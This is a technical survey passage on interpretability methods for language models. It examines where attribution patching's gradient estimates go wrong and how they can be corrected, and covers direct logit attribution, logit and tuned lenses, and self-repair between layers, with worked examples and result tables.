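If $M(a) = a^2$ and a patch changes $a$ from 1 to 2, the output rises from 1 to 4, so the true change is 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the linear estimate is 2. The second derivative is also 2, so adding the second-order term, $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times 1^2 = 1$, gives the exact answer. If the patch instead changes $a$ from 2 to 1, the gradient is 4, so the estimate is −4 although the true change is −3. Attribution patching therefore underestimates the effect in one direction and overestimates it in the other, so its accuracy can depend on which of the two prompts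 supplies the gradient.

The estimate is also more accurate for smaller patches. For a patch from 1 to 1.1, the estimate is 0.2 and the true change is 0.21, an error of 5% compared with 33% for the larger patch. Halving the size of a patch halves the estimate but divides the second-order error by four.

### Small patches and large ones

Nanda tested the method on GPT-2 Small with the name task. The first prompt was "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and its answer is "Mary". In the second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The estimates were close to the measured effects for attention heads, including their queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of most layers. They were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP block.

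Patching a head changes only a small part of the residual stream, whereas patching the residual stream itself replaces everything earlier layers have computed at a position. Nanda suggests that the gradient estimate fails at the first MLP block because that block works like an extension of the token vectors. Since no token lies halfway between "John" and "Mary", nothing requires the model's output to change smoothly between them.

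Zhang and Wang measured the same difference in two models. The table gives the median relative error over many components and prompts.

| Patched activation | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| MLP neurons, after the activation function | 4.3% | not reported |
| MLP neurons, before the activation function | 35.2% | 32.8% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 42.1% |

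### Attention and cancelling effects

With the other scores fixed, the slope of an attention proportion $s$ with respect to its own score is $s(1-s)$, the same as for a class probability. The softmax is therefore nearly flat when a token receives almost all of a head's attention or almost none. If a patch lowers the proportion from 0.99 to 0.01, the true change is −0.98, but the linear estimate is only −0.09 because the slope at the start is 0.0099. The estimate is much better for a moderate change from 0.3 to 0.7, where it gives 0.36 and the true change is 0.4.

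The estimate is too large when the change starts in the steep part and ends in a flat one. From 0.5 to 0.99, the estimate is 1.15 and the true change is 0.49. Nanda considers overestimates less harmful than underestimates, because a researcher can check a component that looks important and reject it, but may never check one that seems irrelevant.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) developed AtP\*, an improved version of attribution patching, to handle saturated attention and effects that cancel. When a patch changes a query or key, AtP\* recalculates the softmax instead of relying on its slope.

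Cancellation arises because a component can affect the output along several paths. Suppose a head raises a logit by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.7 through a later layer, so its total effect is 0.3. If the gradient gives the correct estimate for the direct path but −1.0 instead of −0.7 for the other, the total estimate is zero and the head appears to have no effect. AtP\* repeats the backward pass, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. This makes it unlikely that the same two paths will cancel every time, but it requires more backward passes.

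*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2026) addresses how the softmax redistributes attention. Attention proportions must add up to 1, so when one token loses attention, the others gain it. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with scores of 5, 5 and 0, and the values it reads from them are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 0.997. Lowering the first score to 0 only reduces the output to 0.993, because most of the first token's attention moves to the second. Lowering both scores to 0 reduces it to 0.667. GIM changes the backward pass through the softmax so that tokens that can replace each other still receive credit.

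The small gradient in this example is nearly right for one token at a time. This may explain why GIM gives mixed results when researchers compare it with patching single components. Zhang and Wang tested 13 combinations of model and task, and GIM increased the error for the five most important heads in 12 of them. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, and AtP\* reduced it to 2.9%. However, Zhang and Wang used their own version of AtP\*, which they describe differently from the original, so this result is weak evidence about the original method.

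### Normalisation

Attribution patching was less accurate than Nanda expected for the residual stream near the last layer. Nanda had expected it to work almost perfectly there because little of the network remains, and attributed the errors to the final normalisation. Rescaling a vector to a fixed length removes any change in its length, so the gradient-based estimate leaves out the part of a patch that points along the current vector.

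Suppose a model rescales a two-entry vector to length 1, then outputs the first entry minus the second. If a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1), the output falls from 1 to −1. The gradient at (1, 0) is 0 for the first entry and −1 for the second, so the estimated change is −1 instead of −2. For a patch a tenth as large, from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), the estimate is −0.1 and the true change is −0.117. Normalisation therefore makes the estimate less accurate for larger patches, which fits the difference between heads and the residual stream.

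Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing the nonlinear part of normalisation from GPT-2. They replaced each vector's standard deviation with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, with only a small loss of accuracy in predicting text. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models for just as long with normalisation in place.

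Removing normalisation made direct logit attribution exact. This common method calculates how much a head adds directly to a token's logit, treating the divisor in the final normalisation as constant. In the original GPT-2 Small, its scores differed from the true direct effects by 49% of their average size. The error was 58% in the control and 0% in the model without normalisation, where the last step is linear and the two calculations are necessarily identical.

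Removing normalisation did not make attribution patching more accurate. The researchers applied the method to the residual stream before each block, using 480 prompts from the name task, and found similar errors in all three versions of GPT-2 Small. Each layer's absolute error, summed over all token positions, was on average 0.026 higher without normalisation than in the control, with a standard deviation across layers of 0.082, so there was no clear difference.

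This is good evidence that normalisation isn't the main reason attribution patching fails on GPT-2 Small's residual stream. The remaining nonlinearities are the attention softmax, the products of attention weights and values, and the MLP activation functions. Normalisation may still cause much of the error in the original model, because fine-tuning may have made other parts of the network more nonlinear to replace it.

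### Errors across models and tasks

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patching in five model families. They swapped the names in the name task, and replaced one early token with a random one in the year task and in a set of factual statements. The output was the log-probability of the correct next token. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

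| Model | Name task | Year task | Factual statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 44.1% | not reported |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | not reported | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | not reported | not reported | 60.8% |

These errors are much larger than the 4% to 5% median for all heads, so attribution patching is less reliable for the heads that researchers most want to find. The task matters more than model size. Every model tested on several tasks has its highest error on factual statements. The random replacement token cannot fully explain this, because the year task also uses one. Gemma-2-2B's low error on the year task is hard to compare with the other results because Gemma splits two-digit years into separate tokens.

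### Local and downstream curvature

According to Zhang and Wang, most of the error comes from how the later network responds to the patch, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. In their tests on neurons, the curvature of the whole output with respect to a neuron's input $z$ was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's local curvature $f''(z)$, where $f$ is the activation function. The two had almost no correlation (0.04), and using $f''(z)$ to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%.

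This comparison leaves out a factor, however. With $x = f(z)$ for the neuron's activation, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'(x)\,f''(z) + M''(x)\,f'(z)^2.$$

The local contribution is $M'(x)\,f''(z)$, where $M'(x)$ is the neuron's effect on the output and varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron. Using $f''(z)$ alone omits this factor, so a low correlation is unsurprising and the correction has the wrong scale.

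The errors for neurons suggest a local cause. Replacing a neuron's value before the activation function has the same true effect as replacing the corresponding value after it, but in Pythia-410M the median error was 35.2% before and only 4.3% after. The later estimate contains only downstream error, so most of the 35.2% probably comes from the activation function. Zhang and Wang's explanation is more convincing for head outputs and the residual stream, because any nonlinearity that affects those patches must come after them.

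### A reliability score

Since exact patching is too slow to check every estimate, Zhang and Wang propose a score that compares the second-order term with the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

If $a$ goes from 1 to 2, the estimate for $a^2$ is 2 and the correction is 1, so the score is 0.5. A score close to 1 means that curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. Computing the score takes a second backward pass, which gives the product of the Hessian with $\delta$ without forming the full Hessian.

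A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the 3,600 heads and neurons tested in Pythia-410M. These included 89% of the components with a relative error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. Excluding the quarter of components with the smallest patches or effects made the score much better at separating reliable from unreliable estimates.

In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching underestimates the effect of L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4, counting from zero), which belongs to the known circuit for the name task. Exact patching gave the head an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold. Adding the second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

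### Is there a general depth pattern?

Gradient estimates can improve towards the output because fewer nonlinear layers remain. Suppose two layers each square their input, so the output is $(a^2)^2$, and a patch raises $a$ from 1 to 1.1. The output increases by 0.464. Multiplying the gradient at the first layer's input by the change in $a$ gives an estimate of 0.4, which is 14% too low. At the second layer's input, the activation changes from 1 to 1.21, and the same method gives 0.42, which is 10% too low. The second estimate is better because it uses the first layer's actual output instead of a linear approximation of it.

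But if the second layer takes the square root instead, the output equals $a$ again. The gradient at the first layer now gives the exact change of 0.1, while the gradient at the second gives 0.105. Curvature in one layer can offset curvature in another, so using a layer closer to the output does not guarantee a smaller error.

Measurements in real models also vary. In GPT-2 Small, the constant $L$, which measures how fast the curvature changes, fell steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. In Gemma-2-2B, it stayed roughly level across layers, apart from a few spikes. $L$ limits the error that remains after a second-order correction, so even the trend in GPT-2 does not show how the uncorrected error changes with depth.

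For Pythia-410M on the name task, high reliability scores were concentrated in layers 11 to 15 of 24, where the task's circuit is located. Zhang and Wang included only the quarter of heads with the largest effects, so the result shows where unreliable estimates matter for this task, not that middle layers are generally more curved.

Larger effects can also lead to larger errors late in the network. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features in each of layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 Small. These features are directions in the residual stream found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into simpler parts. The average absolute error was 14 times as large at layer 9, probably because more features there had large effects. The estimates' correlation with exact patching was above 0.999 at both layers.

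*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares gradient estimates with exact patching in two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Both models predict a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instruction, for example by replacing words with synonyms, reversing directions or deleting the text. They then patched the attention output of individual layers in the part of the model that generates movements, and measured how far the predicted movements were from a recorded demonstration.

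The correlation between estimates and measured effects was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. When the instruction reversed a direction, the estimates for some layers of π0.5 were close to zero although patching had a strong negative effect. Excluding these cases raised the rank correlation only from 0.10 to 0.25.

Wulff and Cangelosi give conflicting accounts of how depth affects the estimates in π0.5. In one comparison, the estimates followed the measured effects reasonably well in early layers but fell increasingly short of them in later layers, except for reversed directions. Elsewhere, including in the conclusion, they describe the estimates as least accurate in early layers, so the paper's results cannot support a depth pattern in either direction. The two models differ more clearly, which shows that good agreement in one model doesn't guarantee good agreement in another of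 the same type.

The only remaining pattern is that estimates tend to be more reliable when little nonlinear computation follows the component, but a large patch or a saturated component can still make them unreliable. Nanda similarly says that for circuits, the relevant distance is to the end of the circuit, which may be in the middle of the model. Researchers therefore need to check estimates separately for each model, task and type of component.

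### Second-order corrections

The most direct remedy is to add the second-order term to the estimate. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as ordinary attribution patching. A single correction reduced the error for the five most important heads in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task. In the other, Pythia-410M on the name task, it raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%.

For the saturating function $1 - e^{-5x}$, a second-order correction makes the linear estimate worse. When a patch moves $x$ from 0 to 1, the linear estimate is 5 and the true change is 0.993. The second-order correction is −12.5, which turns the estimate into −7.5. The correction has the right sign but is too large because it uses the curvature at $x = 0$ for the entire patch.

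Starting from the flat end, at $x = 1$, doesn't solve the problem. The correction only moves the estimate from −0.034 to −0.118, while the true change is −0.993. The slope and curvature at that point don't show how steep the function is further away.

Zhang and Wang therefore divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and recompute both terms at each step:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta.$$

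For the saturating function, five steps from 0 to 1 give 0.79 and ten steps give 0.95. The upper limit on the error shrinks as $1/K^2$. The table compares the single correction with five steps and with integrated gradients, computed over ten points for one head at a time.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
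| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| GPT-2 Small, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

Using five steps reduced the error in all 13 combinations tested, but most of the error on factual statements remained. With enough points, integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect of patching it. On the name task with Pythia-410M, however, raising the number of points from 10 to 35 did not reduce the error, which was 18.5% with 35 points. Either the output changes too abruptly for 35 points to capture, or part of the measured error comes from something other than curvature, such as a difference between the patches being compared.

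Integrated gradients also takes a lot of compute when each head has its own path. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points on each path requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for each task. Zhang and Wang report that the single correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on large models.

Part of this saving comes from calculating the corrections for all components together, which can introduce another error. For example, if $M = ab$ and we patch only $a$ from 1 to 2 while $b$ stays at 1, the linear estimate of 1 is exact. If the calculation also includes a change in $b$ from 1 to 2, it gives $a$ a correction of 0.5, its share of the second-order term, although patching $a$ alone requires no correction. Calculating each component's correction separately avoids this error but requires more computation.

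The corrections also improved the selection of components. On the year task in GPT-2 Small, using five steps raised the overlap between the five highest-ranked heads and the five with the largest true effects from 70% to 83%. In a separate test of circuits, the stepwise method gave more faithful results than both ordinary edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradients variant in five of six model-task combinations.

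### Learning from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which uses the errors in some components' estimates to correct the estimates for others. It relies on the observation that many components have errors with the same sign on a given prompt. Guided-AP measures a representative sample of components exactly, shifts all unmeasured estimates by the median error in that sample, and uses the rest of its budget to patch the components with the largest estimates exactly.

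For example, if five neurons have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, the median error is 0.02. Shifting the first four estimates by this amount reduces their total error from 0.08 to 0.02. The fifth needs exact patching, because the same shift would only reduce its error to 0.48.

In tests on MLP neurons, Guided-AP used 256 exact measurements per layer, which covered only about 1% of the neurons in the largest model. Compared with spending the same computing time on exact patching of the largest estimates alone, it reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

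The sample used to calculate the median error has to represent ordinary components. When the researchers used the components with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the average error in eight of nine settings. Those components are unusual, so their median error is a poor estimate of the other components' errors.

Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and correct for it. For factual statements, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B without any exact measurements on the new prompts. On the name task, the correction increased the error by 52% on Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues think selection bias is responsible, because the method had measured components mainly on prompts where their estimates were large. Where the correction helps, they calculate that it saves more computation than it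 uses after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

### Changing the backward signal

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) proposed relevance patching (RelP) to find circuits more faithfully without a separate run for each component. RelP keeps attribution patching's formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Like LRP, it can pass credit through flat regions but depends on the choice of propagation rule. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their main comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail.

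A gradient taken halfway between the two activations removes the second-order error without a Hessian. For $a^2$ between 1 and 2, the gradient at 1.5 is 3, which is exactly the true change. In general, expanding the function around the midpoint $m$ gives, for a single number,

$$M\!\left(m+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) - M\!\left(m-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) = M'(m)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{24}M'''(m)\,\delta^3 + \dots$$

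The second-order terms are equal on both sides of the midpoint, so they cancel. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves the corresponding result for replacing the entire residual stream vector at one position. If a researcher replaces only part of the vector but still takes the gradient at the midpoint of the full change, the second-order error returns.

The midpoint gradient is certain to be more accurate than an endpoint gradient only for sufficiently small patches. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $1 - e^{-5x}$ increases by 0.993, but the midpoint gradient gives an estimate of 0.41. This is closer than the estimate from either endpoint, but less than half the true change. The method is also slower than attribution patching, because isolating each component requires a separate run with that component at its midpoint.

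Holding attention constant avoids errors from the softmax without extra computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* tested this on input tokens in BERT. It compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP, which holds attention constant, with the measured effect of masking one token at a time. For short sentences from film reviews, the average correlation with the measured effects was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. For longer reviews, it rose only from 0.25 to 0.26.

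In the paper, changing the rule in one layer at a time gave the largest gains in middle-to-late layers. Several of these layers distributed attention fairly evenly. If the attention scores are large but similar, removing one token can change the distribution too much for the slope at the original scores to capture.

A separate problem with AttnLRP's equal split between two factors is that the result depends on the order of multiplication. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, multiplying the first two numbers first gives them 6 each and the last number 12. Multiplying the last two first gives the first number 12 and the others 6 each. Both orders compute the same function, and removing any of the three numbers has the same effect.

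Treating attention as constant, as CP-LRP does, does not always improve attributions, since AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP in Achtibat and colleagues' removal tests on Llama 2. The BERT experiment scored input words rather than internal components, so its layer pattern may not apply to attribution patching of heads or MLP blocks.

| Method | Computing cost | Evidence of improvement | Main weakness |
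|---|---|---|---|
| Single second-order correction | Two backward passes | Lower error in 13 of 14 combinations | Can overshoot on large patches |
| Five-step correction | Ten backward passes | Lower error in all 13 combinations tested | Large errors remain for factual statements |
| Guided-AP on one prompt | 256 exact measurements per layer | 11% to 26% lower error than exact patching of the largest estimates | Needs new measurements for every prompt |
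| Guided-AP across prompts | Exact measurements on earlier prompts | 75% to 79% lower error in average effects for facts | 52% higher error in one name-task test |
| Midpoint gradient | One gradient for each isolated patch | Removes the second-order error | Can still miss abrupt changes |
| Constant attention in LRP | No extra passes | Correlation of 0.52 instead of 0.22 for short sentences | Almost no gain for long reviews |

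For a first search, Nanda recommends using attribution patching to select promising components and then patching those exactly. The exact patching removes false positives, but it doesn't recover false negatives such as L4H11, which is left out if only the top 20 components are selected. Adding components with high reliability scores to the exact tests would have caught that head.

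## Direct contributions to the output and compensation by later layers

Attribution patching estimates how the output changes when one component changes and the later layers respond. A simpler calculation leaves out that response and measures only what the component itself adds to the output. This is possible because the residual stream after the last layer is the sum of the token vector $h^{(0)}$ and the outputs of all attention blocks, $a^{(l)}$, and MLP blocks, $m^{(l)}$. To get a word's logit, the model normalises this sum and takes its dot product with the word's output vector $u$. If the divisor in the normalisation keeps its actual value $\sigma$, the logit splits into separate terms:

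$$\text{logit} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(h^{(0)}\cdot u + \sum_l a^{(l)}\cdot u + \sum_l m^{(l)}\cdot u\Big).$$

Direct logit attribution (DLA) uses these terms as scores. Splitting the attention terms further gives a score for each head. To explain why a model preferred "Mary" to "John", researchers replace $u$ with the difference between the two words' output vectors.

Direct logit attribution (DLA) needs one forward pass and no gradients, so saturation and gradient noise cannot distort it. Its scores add up to the logit, but they only approximate the effect of deleting a term, because the deletion also changes the divisor used in normalisation. That error disappeared when Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from GPT-2.

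### Direct, indirect and total effects

Suppose the residual stream has two entries and the output is the second one. An early component A writes (2, 0). A later component B adds three times the first entry to the second, so it writes (0, 6). The final stream is (2, 6) and the output is 6. DLA gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 6. But without A, the first entry would be 0, so B would write (0, 0) and the output would fall to 0.

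McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define three effects of changing a component:

- The total effect is the change in the output when all later components respond.
- The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output.
- The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps its original output, but the later components behave as if it had changed.

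| Removed component | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 × 0 = 0 | −6 | −6 |
| B | −6 | 0 | −6 |

With a fixed divisor, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Direct contributions sum to the actual output, but the total effects of A and B sum to −12, twice that output, because both components lie on the same path and the output is counted again at each step.

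McGrath and colleagues measured these effects in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts. Removing an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect. For the last few layers, only the direct effect mattered, because few layers remained to respond. A component can have a direct effect only at the token position where the model makes its prediction, because information from any other position has to reach that one through a later attention head.

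Direct logit attribution (DLA) favours late layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds that the later half of a model receives about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. However, removing the 16 highest-scoring components changed 32% of predictions when they came from the later half and 29% when they came from the earlier half, so the two halves had nearly equal causal effects.

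### Decoding the middle layers

The logit lens applies the model's output step to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{(l)}) = \text{LN}(h^{(l)})\,W_U,$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$ and $W_U$ contains the output vectors of all words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a 12-layer model that processes the sequence A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and rise to first place by the last layer.

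The lens often gives poor readings in early layers. In the two-entry example, the stream between A and B is (2, 0), so the lens gives 0, although the stream already contains what B needs to produce 6. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, identify two causes. Later layers add a vector that is not zero on average, and the lens leaves it out. The model also represents the same information in different directions at different depths, while the lens always uses the directions of the last layer.

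Belrose and colleagues obtained no plausible predictions from the logit lens before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also systematically favoured some words. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits.

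The fact that the residual stream is a sum does not guarantee that the logit lens can decode a middle layer. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that changing one term in the sum also changes the later terms nonlinearly. The logit lens therefore has to be tested by experiment.

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens adds a learned matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h^{(l)}) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l).$$

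The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output while the model stays fixed. It predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth and had much less bias. A lens trained on one layer usually also worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss in performance, which suggests that the directions change gradually between layers.

In the two-entry example, a tuned lens could learn to triple the first entry and move it to the second. It would then give 6 directly after A, even with B disabled, because it has learned to do what B does. The tuned lens therefore shows what can be predicted from a layer rather than what that layer contributes directly. However, Belrose and colleagues found that directions with a strong influence on the tuned lens also tended to influence the model's output, so the lens does not rely mainly on irrelevant information.

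### When a change in the input reaches the output direction

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how the effect of removing text develops with depth. They gave five Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 500 passages with true-or-false questions. They then removed one segment of the prompt at a time, typically a sentence, and compared the normalised residual stream before and after at every layer. Let $\Delta z$ be the change in this stream and $v$ the difference between the output vectors for "true" and "false". The change in the model's preference, as the logit lens measures it, is

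$$\Delta \ell = \Delta z\cdot v = \lVert\Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A large change has no effect on this preference if it is perpendicular to $v$.

| Measurement | Early in the network | Late in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change, $\lVert\Delta z\rVert$ | Appears within the first tenth of the depth | Stays roughly level |
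| Part aligned with the output, $\lvert\Delta\ell\rvert$ | About 0.05 to 0.1 for the first half | Grows by one to two orders of magnitude in the last 30% of layers |

The late growth comes from a change in the disturbance's angle, not its size. For example, the changes (10, 0.1) and (8, 6) both have a length of about 10. If the output depends only on the second entry, the effect is 0.1 for the first change and 6 for the second.

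A segment that decides the answer can therefore appear unimportant under the logit lens halfway through the network, even if the model has already processed it. Chlenski and colleagues used the final output direction at every depth, so they could not detect an answer that the model represents in another direction. Across all words, the lens's predictions came close to the model's final prediction only in the last one to three layers.

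Readings from early layers also differ between models. Pairs of models largely agreed on which removals caused large disturbances, with a squared correlation of about 0.65 to 0.85 over most of the depth. They agreed much less on the part of the disturbance aligned with the output, where the squared correlation was at most about 0.08 in the first 55% of the depth and reached 0.40 at the end.

### Components that erase earlier outputs

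DLA assumes that what a component writes stays in the residual stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear exception in gelu-4l, a language model with four layers. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ remained in the stream $s$ with the projection ratio

$$\text{PR}(s,b) = \frac{s\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

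A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio was about 1 until the end of layer 1 and then fell to 0.12 after the attention block of layer 2. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the early head's output.

Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the value vectors these heads received, to test whether the heads were responding to it. The ratio after the block then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on that output.

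Direct logit attribution (DLA) assigns the early head a score for its output and assigns a negative score to the later heads that erase that output. Across pairs of likely next tokens, the two scores had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution on average. The scores still add up correctly, but the early head's score is misleading on its own because it doesn't account for the erasure.

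In one test, the model continued the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom". According to DLA, the early head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". When the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, the head's score hardly changed, so it could not have got the word from the prompt. The same happened with three other prompts, whereas the scores of four comparison heads changed greatly. Averaging over prompts with different answers would help expose such constant contributions.

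This study covered one head in a very small model, but partial erasure is common in larger ones. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, these vectors tended to point in partly opposite directions, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the later layer removes about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote.

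When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer reversed some directions almost completely and reinforced others. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern between neighbouring layers.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, removing a component does less damage than losing its direct effect alone would, even though later components also lose an input. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with outputs from other prompts, and the direct contribution of attention layer 20 increased. They call this compensation the Hydra effect.

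After the removal, late MLP blocks also compensated by lowering the logit of the most likely word less than they had in the intact model. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that directly contributes 1.0 to the logit might lower it by only 0.3.

The source of the compensation changed with depth. Later attention layers contributed much more after removals in early layers, but by layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLP blocks. Direct effect and compensation were also most closely related at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. Models can learn self-repair without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and that researchers had suspected was the cause. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it.

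Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Researchers found self-repair in many late heads across models with up to 7 billion parameters. Removing heads in early layers more often caused further damage downstream. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads had large direct effects that showed no clear relation to the result of removing the head.

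### How normalisation compensates

Part of the compensation requires no response from any head or neuron. Removing a head usually shortens the final residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ is the divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no other component responds, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

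Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution leaves 14.5, which the change in the divisor scales up to 14.79. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They call this figure rough, and elsewhere describe it as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. They also found that replacing a head's output with zeros can change the normalisation divisor more than replacing it with the head's output on another text, so the result depends on how the head's output is removed.

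Normalisation can explain a much smaller share of the compensation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that it explained at most 4.5% in their tests. They changed only one or two neurons, which probably affects the length of the residual stream less than removing a whole head does.

### Standing opposition or dormant backups

Erasure and backup can give the same result in a removal test. Suppose a component contributes 1.0 to the output and a later one always subtracts 70% of that contribution. The output is 0.3, and removing the first component lowers it to 0. Now suppose the later component normally contributes nothing, but adds 0.7 when the first is missing. Removing the first component then lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.7. Both removals lower the output by 0.3, although only the second case involves a backup.

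Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is really standing opposition of the first kind. They tested four language models on true-or-false statements and changed the signal in the most important neurons by degrees, from its normal value to that of the opposite answer. For a later component $r$, they propose the law

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda,$$

where $E_r$ is its contribution to the answer and $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, from 1 (normal) to −1 (reversed). If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component opposes the signal even in the intact model. A backup that switched on only after a loss would produce a bend instead of a straight line.

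The researchers tested 81 later directions. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two other strengths fairly well. This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair is the release of existing opposition, but it does not show that all of it is, because the researchers had selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, only seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law.

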